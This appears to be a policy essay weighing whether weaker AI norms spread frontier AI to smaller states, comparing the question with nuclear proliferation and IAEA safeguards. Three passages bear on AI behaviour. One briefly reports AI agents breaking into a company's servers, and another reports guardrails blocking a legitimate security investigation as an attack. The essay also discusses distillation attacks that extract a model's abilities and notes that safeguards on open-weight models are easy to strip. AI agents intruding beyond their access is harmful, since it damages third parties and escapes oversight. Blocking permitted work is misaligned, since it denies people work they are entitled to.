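# Whether Weaker Norms Spread Frontier AI to Smaller States

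## Frontier AI, the ways a state can get it, and the norms in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, finding a fault in a program and working through a chemistry problem. Current examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Companies in the United States and China make the leading models. Smaller states are all other countries, from France to Kenya. They are small only in comparison with those two, and analysts usually call the richer and more capable ones middle powers.

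Governments and companies have formed expectations of one another about who should hold back from building these models, who may pass them on, and who can count on continued use. These shared expectations are norms, and they can influence behavior without a treaty. The question of whether smaller states build or acquire advanced AI when such norms weaken has an obvious precedent in the spread of nuclear weapons. For AI, the answer depends a good deal on what a model physically is and what a state must own to use one.

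### Making and running a frontier model

A finished model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one node in a network of calculations affects another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes how training sets a model's weights. Developers first collect and clean a vast number of examples of text, images and other data from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed these examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the network can handle material that was not in its training data. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The processing power involved is called "compute".

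Post-training follows, and uses less compute but a lot of labour. People rate the model's answers, automatic checks mark its mathematics and code, and developers use the results to adjust the weights. Developers also add other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, before releasing the model to customers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the report's estimate, which uses evidence from before December 2025. Some of that money pays for researchers, whose know-how isn't stored in the model file.

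All of this is training. Running the finished model is called inference, and it also needs chips, so a state that has only the model file can't use it until it finds machines. "Reasoning" models have increased this need because they work through intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing per question. Even so, running a model costs far less than making one. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that a domestic facility able to serve good models to a government and its critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while competing at the frontier would cost billions. The two University of Surrey researchers offer these figures only as orders of magnitude, and they posted the paper without peer review because events were moving fast.

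Developers release models in two main ways. A closed model stays on servers the developer controls, and customers send it questions over the internet. Anyone may download the file of an open-weight model and run it.

### Five routes to a capable model

Most governments rent frontier AI. A ministry pays for access and sends its questions to machines that someone else runs. The state holds its own documents, its staff's experience and any software it has built around the service. The developer can close the account, and so can the developer's government. In June 2026, for example, a United States directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide at short notice. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI companies that depend on borrowed money might fail or change hands.

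Moving the servers inside the country gives a state only limited control over its AI. Vendors sell such arrangements as "sovereign AI", meaning a state's control over some or all of the models, chips, data and services it relies on. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) summarises a Stanford report on the offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report finds that buyers gain more control over location and legal jurisdiction, but almost none over the underlying technology.

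A state can instead download an open-weight model and train it a little further on its own laws, languages or medical records. This fine-tuning costs single-digit millions of dollars per model, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. The state then has a complete copy that nobody can recall, which is the main attraction for a government afraid of being cut off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this permanence among the dangers of open release, because criminals' copies can't be recalled either and the safeguards on open models are easier to remove.

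Whoever controls a closed model also controls which jobs it will do. When OpenAI's software agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation. Safety guardrails on Anthropic's closed models had misclassified the work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

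The owner of a downloaded model can still lose access to future versions, because the developer may stop publishing them or a government may forbid their publication. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep their own copies of models, and the machines to run them, rather than rely on a download site staying open.

Distillation trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own products. It can take very little data: the safety report mentions researchers who tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. A state that uses distillation gets the student's weights, and keeps them even if the teacher's owner notices and closes its account. But the state needs a decent model to start from, and imitation alone cannot make the student better than the best existing model.

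Washington and Beijing are now in dispute over distillation without the model owner's consent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting its model's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. In September three American security agencies named six, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Beijing rejects such claims, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. It is uncertain how much distillation contributes to Chinese laboratories' progress. Just Security cites a Brookings Institution view that it may partly explain how they approach American performance with far less compute. Anthropic claims a larger effect, but it sells the model in question, and its account supports the case for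 chip export controls, which the company backs. Neither list of accused companies includes any from smaller states.

Theft would give a state the frontier model itself. RAND, an American research institute, argued in 2024 that a model's weights are the product of its developer's spending on data, algorithms and compute, so an attacker who copies them can exploit that investment directly. The developer cannot take the copy back, though its government might punish the thief. The thief gets the model only as it was when stolen, without updates or the team that could build a successor, and still has to find chips to run it.

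Training a model at home leaves a state with more than any other route does, because it has the weights, the data and people who know how to do it again. Foreigners cannot withdraw that model, but they can refuse to sell the chips for the next one and hire the researchers away.

A state that trains its own models can reach advanced AI more easily than the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost single-digit millions in 2026. A determined state, they write, "can always build last year's model". But they also cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) states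 that no middle power acting alone can match either country.

A state that rents access to a model can lose it overnight. A state that holds the weights, however it got them, can only be cut off from later models and chips, but that still gives suppliers considerable leverage because models become outdated quickly and smaller states import most of their chips.

### Restraint, supply and assurance

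"Norms around frontier AI" is too broad a phrase to use in a test, because it covers several expectations that can change independently. Three of them matter for the spread of the technology.

A restraint norm is the shared expectation that those who can build or use a dangerous system will hold back until it is safe. A company follows this norm when it delays a release until outside testers have finished. If the norm weakens, demand for frontier AI should rise, because a government that was content to wait as long as others did too will now expect its rivals to go ahead, and will start to see its own caution as a disadvantage.

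A supply norm is the shared expectation that those who hold a dangerous technology do not pass it on freely. During the Cold War, Western states coordinated their limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still covers goods with both civilian and military uses. When a supply norm weakens, states can acquire the technology more easily, even if their demand for it has not grown.

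Such norms are hard to keep for software. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, as Woodward and Rogoyski recall. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source code, and the government had largely dismantled the rules by 2000.

Access assurance is the expectation that a supplier will not cut off partners who depend on its technology. When that expectation weakens, even friendly states should want their own technology. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. For years the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe, Russia and China each to build its own system (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises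 about AI are even harder to believe, because the product belongs to private firms with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

The GPS precedent is better evidence of why states would want their own frontier AI than of whether they would get it. Russia and China are great powers, and Europe pooled its money. A mid-sized state with the same worry about GPS could not build its own system, and most smaller states are in that position with frontier AI because of its cost.

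This three-way division is a working one, and a single event can push two of the norms in opposite directions. The June 2026 directive both tightened supply and damaged assurance. A Chinese company that publishes its weights loosens supply and also gives foreign users a model that nobody can switch off. No definite prediction therefore follows from "weakening norms" in general. Easier supply should lead to downloads and purchases, and might well make states less willing to train models at home. Weaker assurance should lead to domestic data centres, stored copies of open models and, where a state can afford it, national training runs. The effect of weaker restraint is harder to observe, because it works through what governments expect of each other. The most likely sign would be a state that drops its own safety conditions or brings a programme forward after others have done so.

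### The claim and its rivals

As a causal chain, the claim under test has four links:

1. A norm weakens in a way that governments can see.
2. Officials in a smaller state conclude that they need an advanced AI system of their own, or that one has become easier to get.
3. The state commits money, chips and people that it would otherwise have used elsewhere, or later.
4. It ends up with a system that is more capable, or more firmly in its hands, than the one it would have had.

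The process can fail at any of these points. Officials may become alarmed but spend nothing, or a state may spend heavily and still end up renting the service it runs in a new building.

*Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, published in Abu Dhabi's The National in November 2026, made a version of the claim. It suggested that President Trump's threat to tax American companies that build data centres abroad could accelerate home-grown AI in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The evidence it gives is mostly commercial. The president of a Swiss business school sees American unpredictability as a chance for the Gulf to attract firms seeking a stable jurisdiction, and a Saudi cooling company would welcome fewer American competitors.

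None of that amounts to a national model. The Emirati computing cluster in the same article, Stargate UAE, brings together the local firm G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Earlier that month, the Emirates had joined eight other US partner countries in a pledge to safeguard sensitive AI technology. This suggests that the response to uncertainty in Washington included closer ties with the United States.

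States also pursue national AI programmes for reasons unrelated to norms. The most obvious is industrial policy. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a British plan that offers AI companies incentives to move onshore and that prompted more than £14 billion in investment commitments. Another reason is language. India supports Sarvam, which trains models on Indian languages, for use in health and education, and a state that wants only this does not need frontier AI. A third reason is prestige. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) notes that the capacity to develop and deploy AI increasingly counts towards a country's global standing.

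Fear of falling behind is another rival explanation. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes governments scrambling because they are "fearful of missing out" on the benefits of advanced AI while still suffering its harms. This explanation is the hardest to distinguish from the claim that weaker norms spread frontier AI to smaller states, because the technical advances that alarm governments without a frontier developer also prompt suppliers to restrict access. In June 2026, foreign governments learned within weeks both how powerful Anthropic's newest model was and that Washington could cut off their access to it.

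Timing distinguishes some of these explanations. A programme that began before a norm weakened cannot have started because of the weakening, though it may have grown later because of it. Many programmes began early. Dozens of countries already had strategies for sovereign AI when Chatham House published its paper in February 2026, four months before the withdrawal. A year before that, at a summit in Paris, President Macron of France had called AI "a question of sovereignty and strategic self-determination". These dates are strong evidence against the June withdrawal as the origin of such programmes. They are weaker evidence against weak assurance as a motive, since a government can doubt its supplier long before the supplier does anything.

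The size of a state's response also matters, but a published strategy is a poor measure of it. According to the World Economic Forum, more than 60 countries have a strategy, and only a handful have backed it with dedicated national compute. Spending has to be compared with its earlier trend, because a budget that was already growing every year will also grow in the year after a norm weakens. The kind of spending is also evidence of motive. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about seventy per cent of the projects in the Center for a New American Security's index involve a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. Governments trying to escape American control would be unlikely to choose these partners unless they had concluded that they could not do without American chips and skills.

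The most telling evidence comes from states that did not respond. Nearly every smaller state depended on the same few suppliers in June 2026, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that many middle powers "have yet to make serious moves of any kind". Others chose alternatives to building. Kazakhstan's AI minister, for example, went to Washington in June to join an American-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later to Shanghai to make his country a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organisation, Business Standard reports. These differences would be hard to explain if loss of assurance alone drove states to build. Money, electricity and an existing technology industry presumably account for much of them.

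Inaction may also reflect poverty more than indifference, so the useful comparisons are between states of similar means. Power and cooling for a large data centre take years to arrange, so the absence of one by November 2026 is weak evidence about what a government decided in June.

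## How far nuclear weapons spread, and why

The spread of nuclear weapons allows many comparisons between states of similar means. Since the late 1930s, about thirty governments have looked into building a bomb, and most of them stopped before they had one. Other governments had tried to stop them by persuading them to do without the bomb, restricting sales of the equipment needed to build it, and promising to defend states that had no nuclear weapons, so the record offers evidence on all three approaches.

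### The forecasts of the 1960s and the count today

The best-known forecast is President Kennedy's, from *The President's News Conference* (1963). On 21 March, a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said his hopes were "somewhat dimmed", but he kept pursuing a treaty because he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which as many as 25 nations had the bomb.

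By 1975 the actual number of nuclear-armed states was six or seven. China had tested a bomb in 1964, Israel had secretly built weapons in the late 1960s, and India had exploded a device in 1974 that it described as peaceful. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

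Kennedy had qualified his forecast with "unless we are successful". He got a partial test ban that summer. In 1968 governments began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, except the five that had already tested them. So the forecast may have failed because governments acted to prevent it from coming true. To judge that, we need to know how many states wanted nuclear weapons in the first place.

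Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, reviewed the history country by country and found that 31 states had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired deliverable weapons. So 14 states explored a programme without launching one, and seven launched one without completing it. The ten that acquired weapons are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal.

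These figures are uncertain because governments hide their early work and because a laboratory that could serve either a power station or a bomb is hard to classify. A second published version of Bleek's summary gives 16 programmes instead of 17. Bleek's paper lists where other scholars code the same history differently.

The spread has also slowed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, notes that the first five nuclear states emerged in just under twenty years and the next five in forty. Over those forty years, many more countries acquired the industry and trained physicists that a bomb requires.

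The states that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons did so for different reasons, and only some of these cases count as restraint. Sweden gave up a serious research effort in the late 1960s after a long public debate. War and inspectors ended Iraq's programme after 1991. Libya handed over its equipment in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West.

### Threat, domestic politics and prestige

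In a 1996 essay, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, sorted the motives for building nuclear weapons into three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival threatens it and nobody else will reliably protect it. In the domestic model, the bomb serves people inside the state, such as scientists who want funding or politicians who want votes. In the norms model, leaders build or renounce nuclear weapons based on what they believe a modern, respectable state does.

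Pakistan fits the security model well. In 1971 it lost a war with India, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. In January 1972, two years before India's first nuclear test, Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto told a gathering of scientists that he wanted a bomb. The programme began as a response to a conventional defeat, and the Indian test made it more urgent.

North Korea also faced stronger enemies, and in 1991 it lost its Soviet protector. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it has now assembled about 60 warheads. Domestic politics presumably helped, since a dictatorship that controls its borders and press can make its people bear years of sanctions.

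The security model predicts more proliferation than has occurred. Vietnam, for example, fought both the United States and China but is not known to have started a nuclear weapons programme. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, code each potential nuclear state on the threat it faced, its power relative to its adversaries, and the protection it had from allies. They argue that a threatened state also needs the chance to finish building a bomb. A strong state has that chance, as does a weak one protected by an ally, but a weak state on its own risks attack before the bomb is ready. Israel's air raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 fits this account.

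South Africa is harder to assign to a single model. Its scientists began in the early 1970s with explosives meant for mining, which fits the domestic model. The government then built six weapons while Cuban troops were fighting across the border in Angola, which fits the security model. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after he took office in 1989. By then the Cubans were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, but the white minority government was also preparing to give up power and did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Both changes came within about two years, so their timing doesn't show which one led de Klerk to end the programme.

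Sagan used Ukraine to illustrate the third model. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, and by 1996 it had sent them all to Russia. Sagan argued that the NPT had changed what it meant to have the bomb. France could test one in 1960 and be seen as a great power, but Ukraine would have been seen as an outcast if it had kept its warheads in the 1990s. Ukraine also had more practical reasons to give them up. Moscow still controlled the launch systems, Ukraine was nearly bankrupt, and the United States and Russia offered it money and reactor fuel.

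In Budapest in 1994, Ukraine also received a promise from the United States, Britain and Russia to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It's uncertain whether Ukraine could have turned the inherited warheads into a working deterrent in time, or how much isolation would have harmed it. But any government now asked to give up a weapon in return for a written assurance knows that Russia broke its promise to Ukraine.

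### Guarantees, threats and supply

An ally's promise of protection is the closest nuclear counterpart to access assurance, since in both cases a state does without a capability of its own because it trusts a stronger partner. In South Korea, that trust weakened in the 1970s. The United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee, who doubted that the rest would stay, began a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government negotiated with France for a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials found out, and in 1975 they warned Seoul that it was risking the alliance and the loans for its power reactors. South Korea ratified the NPT that year and dropped the French plant early in 1976.

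The first three links of the causal chain held in South Korea: assurance weakened, officials decided they needed their own weapon, and they committed money to it. The fourth link failed because the country still depended on the United States for its defence and its electricity. That dependence had made American withdrawal alarming, but it also gave Washington the means to stop the weapons effort.

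Taiwan's experience was similar but took longer to resolve. It started work on nuclear weapons after China's 1964 test and had further reason to continue in the 1970s, as Washington moved towards recognising Beijing. American pressure forced it to stop in 1977, but it later resumed work in secret. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear official defected to the United States with the evidence, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor concerned. Both governments stopped because of American pressure, not because they felt safe again.

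Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report that Bleek and Lorber found statistical support for the idea that states under a nuclear guarantee have less incentive to build their own weapons. However, a great power chooses whom to protect, and it may well choose states that would have stayed non-nuclear anyway, or make restraint a condition of its protection. The statistical association therefore probably reflects both reassurance and pressure, much as the South Korean case does.

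The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015) argues in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* that a credible threat of American sanctions has deterred states in the American sphere from seeking nuclear weapons since the 1970s. The sanctions that Washington has actually imposed have usually failed. He explains that the threat alone stops states with much to lose, so sanctions fall only on states that have already decided to accept them. On his account, the failure of imposed sanctions therefore doesn't show that the policy fails.

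Pakistan had decided to accept the penalties for building a bomb. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant, then restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. France, under American pressure, had already backed out of selling Pakistan a plutonium plant, but Pakistan could still enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, brought home designs for enrichment centrifuges, and his purchasing agents bought the parts from European firms. Export limits made the bomb slower and more expensive to build. Khan later sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so a smaller state outside the treaty became a supplier itself.

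Civilian nuclear power is a poor predictor of whether a country will pursue nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* compares countries with and without nuclear energy programmes and finds that those with them were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. The paper argues that although an energy programme provides equipment and training that a weapons programme could use, it also creates political obstacles. The American threat to South Korea's reactor loans is one example.

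The NPT's own effect is the hardest to measure, because states with no interest in a bomb give up nothing by signing. Since the treaty took effect in 1970, no country has carried out its first nuclear test while a member. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, and *The History of Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, dates its withdrawal to January 2003. This pattern could mean that membership restrains states, or only that determined states stay out or leave. Iraq and Libya secretly pursued weapons while they were members, which suggests that the promise alone does not have a strong effect. But the treaty also brings inspections, and a state that wants to build weapons openly must first announce its withdrawal. This gives other states some warning and a legal ground for acting.

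### Whether one bomb leads to the next

Kennedy feared a chain in which one state builds the bomb, its rival follows, and then the rival's rival does too. Scholars call this reactive proliferation, or the nuclear domino theory. Researchers usually test it with a table that has a row for every country in every year. Each row records whether the country explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons that year, its income, alliances and conflicts, and whether a rival had a nuclear programme. A regression then estimates whether states start programmes more often after their rivals do, when the other conditions are equal.

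Bleek examined in his dissertation whether proliferation begets proliferation, and largely concluded that it does not. The Belfer Center announced a seminar he gave at Harvard under the title *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation? Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall*. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way had used the same kind of data in a 2004 study covering 1945 to 2000. They linked proliferation to military threats in general, the lack of a great-power guarantee and weak ties with the world economy.

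Such regressions look more precise than they are, because the data have thousands of rows but very few events, at most 17 programmes and ten acquisitions by Bleek's count. Moving the start of one programme by two years, so that it falls before a rival's test instead of after it, may change the estimate noticeably. Pakistan is hard to classify because its decision came before India's test but after years of Indian nuclear work.

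Miller studied the history of what followed China's 1964 nuclear test and concluded that scholars had gone too far in rejecting the domino theory. He agrees that only India acquired an arsenal in response. But he found that reactions to the test were more common than these scholars believed, and that they came to nothing in significant part because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop them, as it clearly did with Taiwan.

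Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Miller's book for the scholars' forum H-Diplo/ISSF, accepts that after 1964 American officials feared that one country's getting nuclear weapons would lead others to do the same. But he doubts that the year marked a sharp break, because some officials had worried about this earlier. Kennedy's news conference, held 19 months before the Chinese test, supports his view.

The Middle East is the usual counter-example to the idea that one state's bomb sets off a regional chain reaction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that none followed Israel's bomb, although rivals surround the country. That is correct for finished weapons but understates the attempts, since Iraq and Libya both tried to build a bomb.

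The two sides disagree less about how far nuclear weapons spread than about why. If one state's bomb rarely leads others to build their own because most states don't want one, the norm could weaken a good deal without much effect. If it's because Washington stops them, the spread of weapons depends on whether Washington is still willing and able to do so. South Korea and Taiwan are evidence for the second view, and the 14 states that never got past exploring nuclear weapons are at least consistent with the first.

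### The nuclear norm in 2025 and 2026

Several parts of the nuclear order have come under strain in the past two years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic weapons, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for a year, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). President Trump wanted a new treaty instead. His officials want it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and address China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to negotiate at this stage. A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

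New START matters to smaller states, which it never bound, because of the bargain in the NPT, under which other states forgo the bomb while the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, expects the lack of a successor to New START to further undermine the NPT's legitimacy. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that there were about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before. All of that growth was in states that already had the bomb.

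Iran puts a different strain on the treaty. It is an NPT member that has enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade while insisting that its programme is civilian. The United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Other governments could draw opposite lessons. One is that a state risks attack while its programme is unfinished, as Monteiro and Debs would expect of a weak state without a protector. The other is that finishing a bomb deters attack, since North Korea did so and has not been attacked in this way.

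In May the NPT's 191 members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their review conference, which meets roughly every five years. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the impasse largely to a sentence stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the draft had already been watered down, losing its mention of North Korea's programme and its direct call for a New START successor.

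The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". Little changed legally, because the treaty remains in force and its members must still accept inspections. The previous two failures also had local causes, a dispute over a Middle Eastern weapons-free zone in 2015 and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian power plant in 2022. Delegates at all three conferences could refuse a particular sentence and still support the treaty in general.

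American allies' statements about having their own nuclear weapons differ a good deal from their actions. In July 2026, a record 61.1 per cent of South Koreans polled supported the country having its own nuclear weapons, up from 51.8 per cent a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Less than 40 % of S. Koreans say unification with N. Korea necessary* (2026). The institute that commissioned the poll warned against assuming that respondents had weighed the costs or the diplomatic pressure. A Gallup Korea survey in August found 65 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against, with majority support among backers of both main parties, as Kim (2026) reported for iNews24.

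South Korea is pursuing nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons under agreements reached with President Trump in October 2025. *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a survey in which 58 per cent of Americans backed the submarines and 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb. The submarines will give South Korea experience with naval reactors with the consent of the United States, whereas its weapons programme of the 1970s was an attempt to do without its ally.

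Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, has gone further in words, saying that the country could consider its own weapons programme in future, according to UNN's *Poland ruled out deploying nuclear weapons on its territory* (2026). That August article was mainly about a deputy defence minister's statement that Poland would not even host allied warheads. The president's office criticised the government over this, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026). The defence minister has since contradicted his deputy, saying he wants Poland to join both NATO's nuclear sharing, in which allies host American bombs for their own aircraft to carry, and France's plan to extend its nuclear deterrent. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reports his remarks and adds that the NPT and a lack of infrastructure stand in the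 way of a Polish bomb.

Other Europeans have moved in the same direction. SIPRI reports that Germany and several other states want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States, and that President Macron has ordered an increase in French warheads. These moves show that doubt about Washington has raised demand for nuclear protection. So far the non-nuclear allies are seeking that protection from states that already have the bomb.

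None of them is known to have begun a weapons programme. This is fairly good evidence that Poland has not, since it would have to start from very little and in view of inspectors. It is weaker evidence that South Korea has not, since it has a large nuclear industry and once kept such a programme secret from its closest ally.

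## How AI differs from fissile material

Inspectors have a fair chance of spotting a secret nuclear weapons programme because every such programme needs at least a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials are fissile, meaning their atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. The basic physics of a bomb has been in textbooks for decades, and a good workshop can make many of the other parts, but nobody has found a way to build a bomb without fissile material. To limit the spread of AI in the same way, governments would need to control something just as indispensable. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, but specialists disagree about how closely they resemble fissile material in this respect.

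### Why a bomb depends on its material

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that bombs and most reactors use. Enrichment raises that share. A modern plant spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, each of which separates a little of the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. A plant that has made reactor fuel has already done more than half of the work of reaching weapons grade, which is why other governments worry about enrichment in Iran even when Iran calls it civilian.

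Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Technicians then dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel behind thick shielding and separate the plutonium chemically. This is called reprocessing, and South Korea tried to buy a plant for it from France in the 1970s.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains why monitoring has concentrated on enrichment and reprocessing. These processes produce detectable emissions or need large, observable plants, whereas a team can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. A state that obtained ready-made fissile material could skip the stage that others are most likely to notice.

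The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its work around the "significant quantity". The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The figure is higher for less enriched uranium, because a state would still have to enrich it further. In that case it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about ten tonnes of natural uranium.

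These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are larger than the smallest quantities that can explode. Some critics think they are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting the values for weapons-usable material by a factor of about eight. That would set the plutonium threshold at around one kilogram. The two sides disagree about where to set the threshold, but the physics that makes a threshold meaningful does not change from year to year.

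### How inspectors account for it

A government under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each facility. Inspectors then start with the opening stock, add what arrived or was produced, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they can count and measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 300 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If inspectors measure 397 kg, the other 3 kg are "material unaccounted for", which could be residue in the pipes, measurement error or theft.

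In a large plant, measurement errors can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. If a reprocessing plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within one per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras and take surface samples for laboratory analysis.

Inspectors also have limited time to detect a diversion, and the more usable the material, the less time they have. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Starting from spent fuel would take one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors also have to allow for deception. The glossary's examples include false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for an inspection.

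Counting declared material did not stop Iraq, which ran much of its programme at sites it never declared. After 1991 the agency developed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* counts 46 countries with full safeguards but no such protocol in force. For these countries, the agency could conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. The agency has been unable to carry out any safeguards in North Korea since April 2009. So even though inspectors can weigh fissile material, the system depends heavily on governments letting them in.

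### Eight properties side by side

A frontier AI system depends on physical equipment and on information. The two behave so differently that the comparison needs a column for each.

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced chips and data centres | Weights, algorithms and know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used up or copied | Reactors and bombs use it up | Wear out; very hard to copy | Files copy at almost no cost; know-how spreads through people and papers |
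| Threshold or scale | A few kilograms make a bomb possible | More chips allow more, with no natural line | Continuous, and the best level keeps rising |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine, research | Very broad | Very broad |
| Usual owner | States, or firms under close state control | Mostly private firms | Mostly private firms; anyone, if published |
| Cost over time | Falls slowly | Each unit of computing gets cheaper, but leading clusters get bigger | The cost of matching a given level falls quickly |
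| Visibility of production | Needs special plants that often leave traces | Few chip factories, all known; single chips are easy to hide | Very low |
| Reversing a transfer | Possible while the material exists | Possible if someone can find the chips | Practically impossible |
| Remote switch-off by the supplier | No, though it can stop fuel deliveries | Yes if rented; generally no if the buyer holds them | Yes for a model on the developer's servers; no for a downloaded file |

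Copying probably matters most for monitoring. A kilogram of plutonium is in one place at a time, so a theft leaves a gap that an auditor can find. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect the theft by checking for missing stock, as they do with plutonium. At best, a developer might notice the copying itself.

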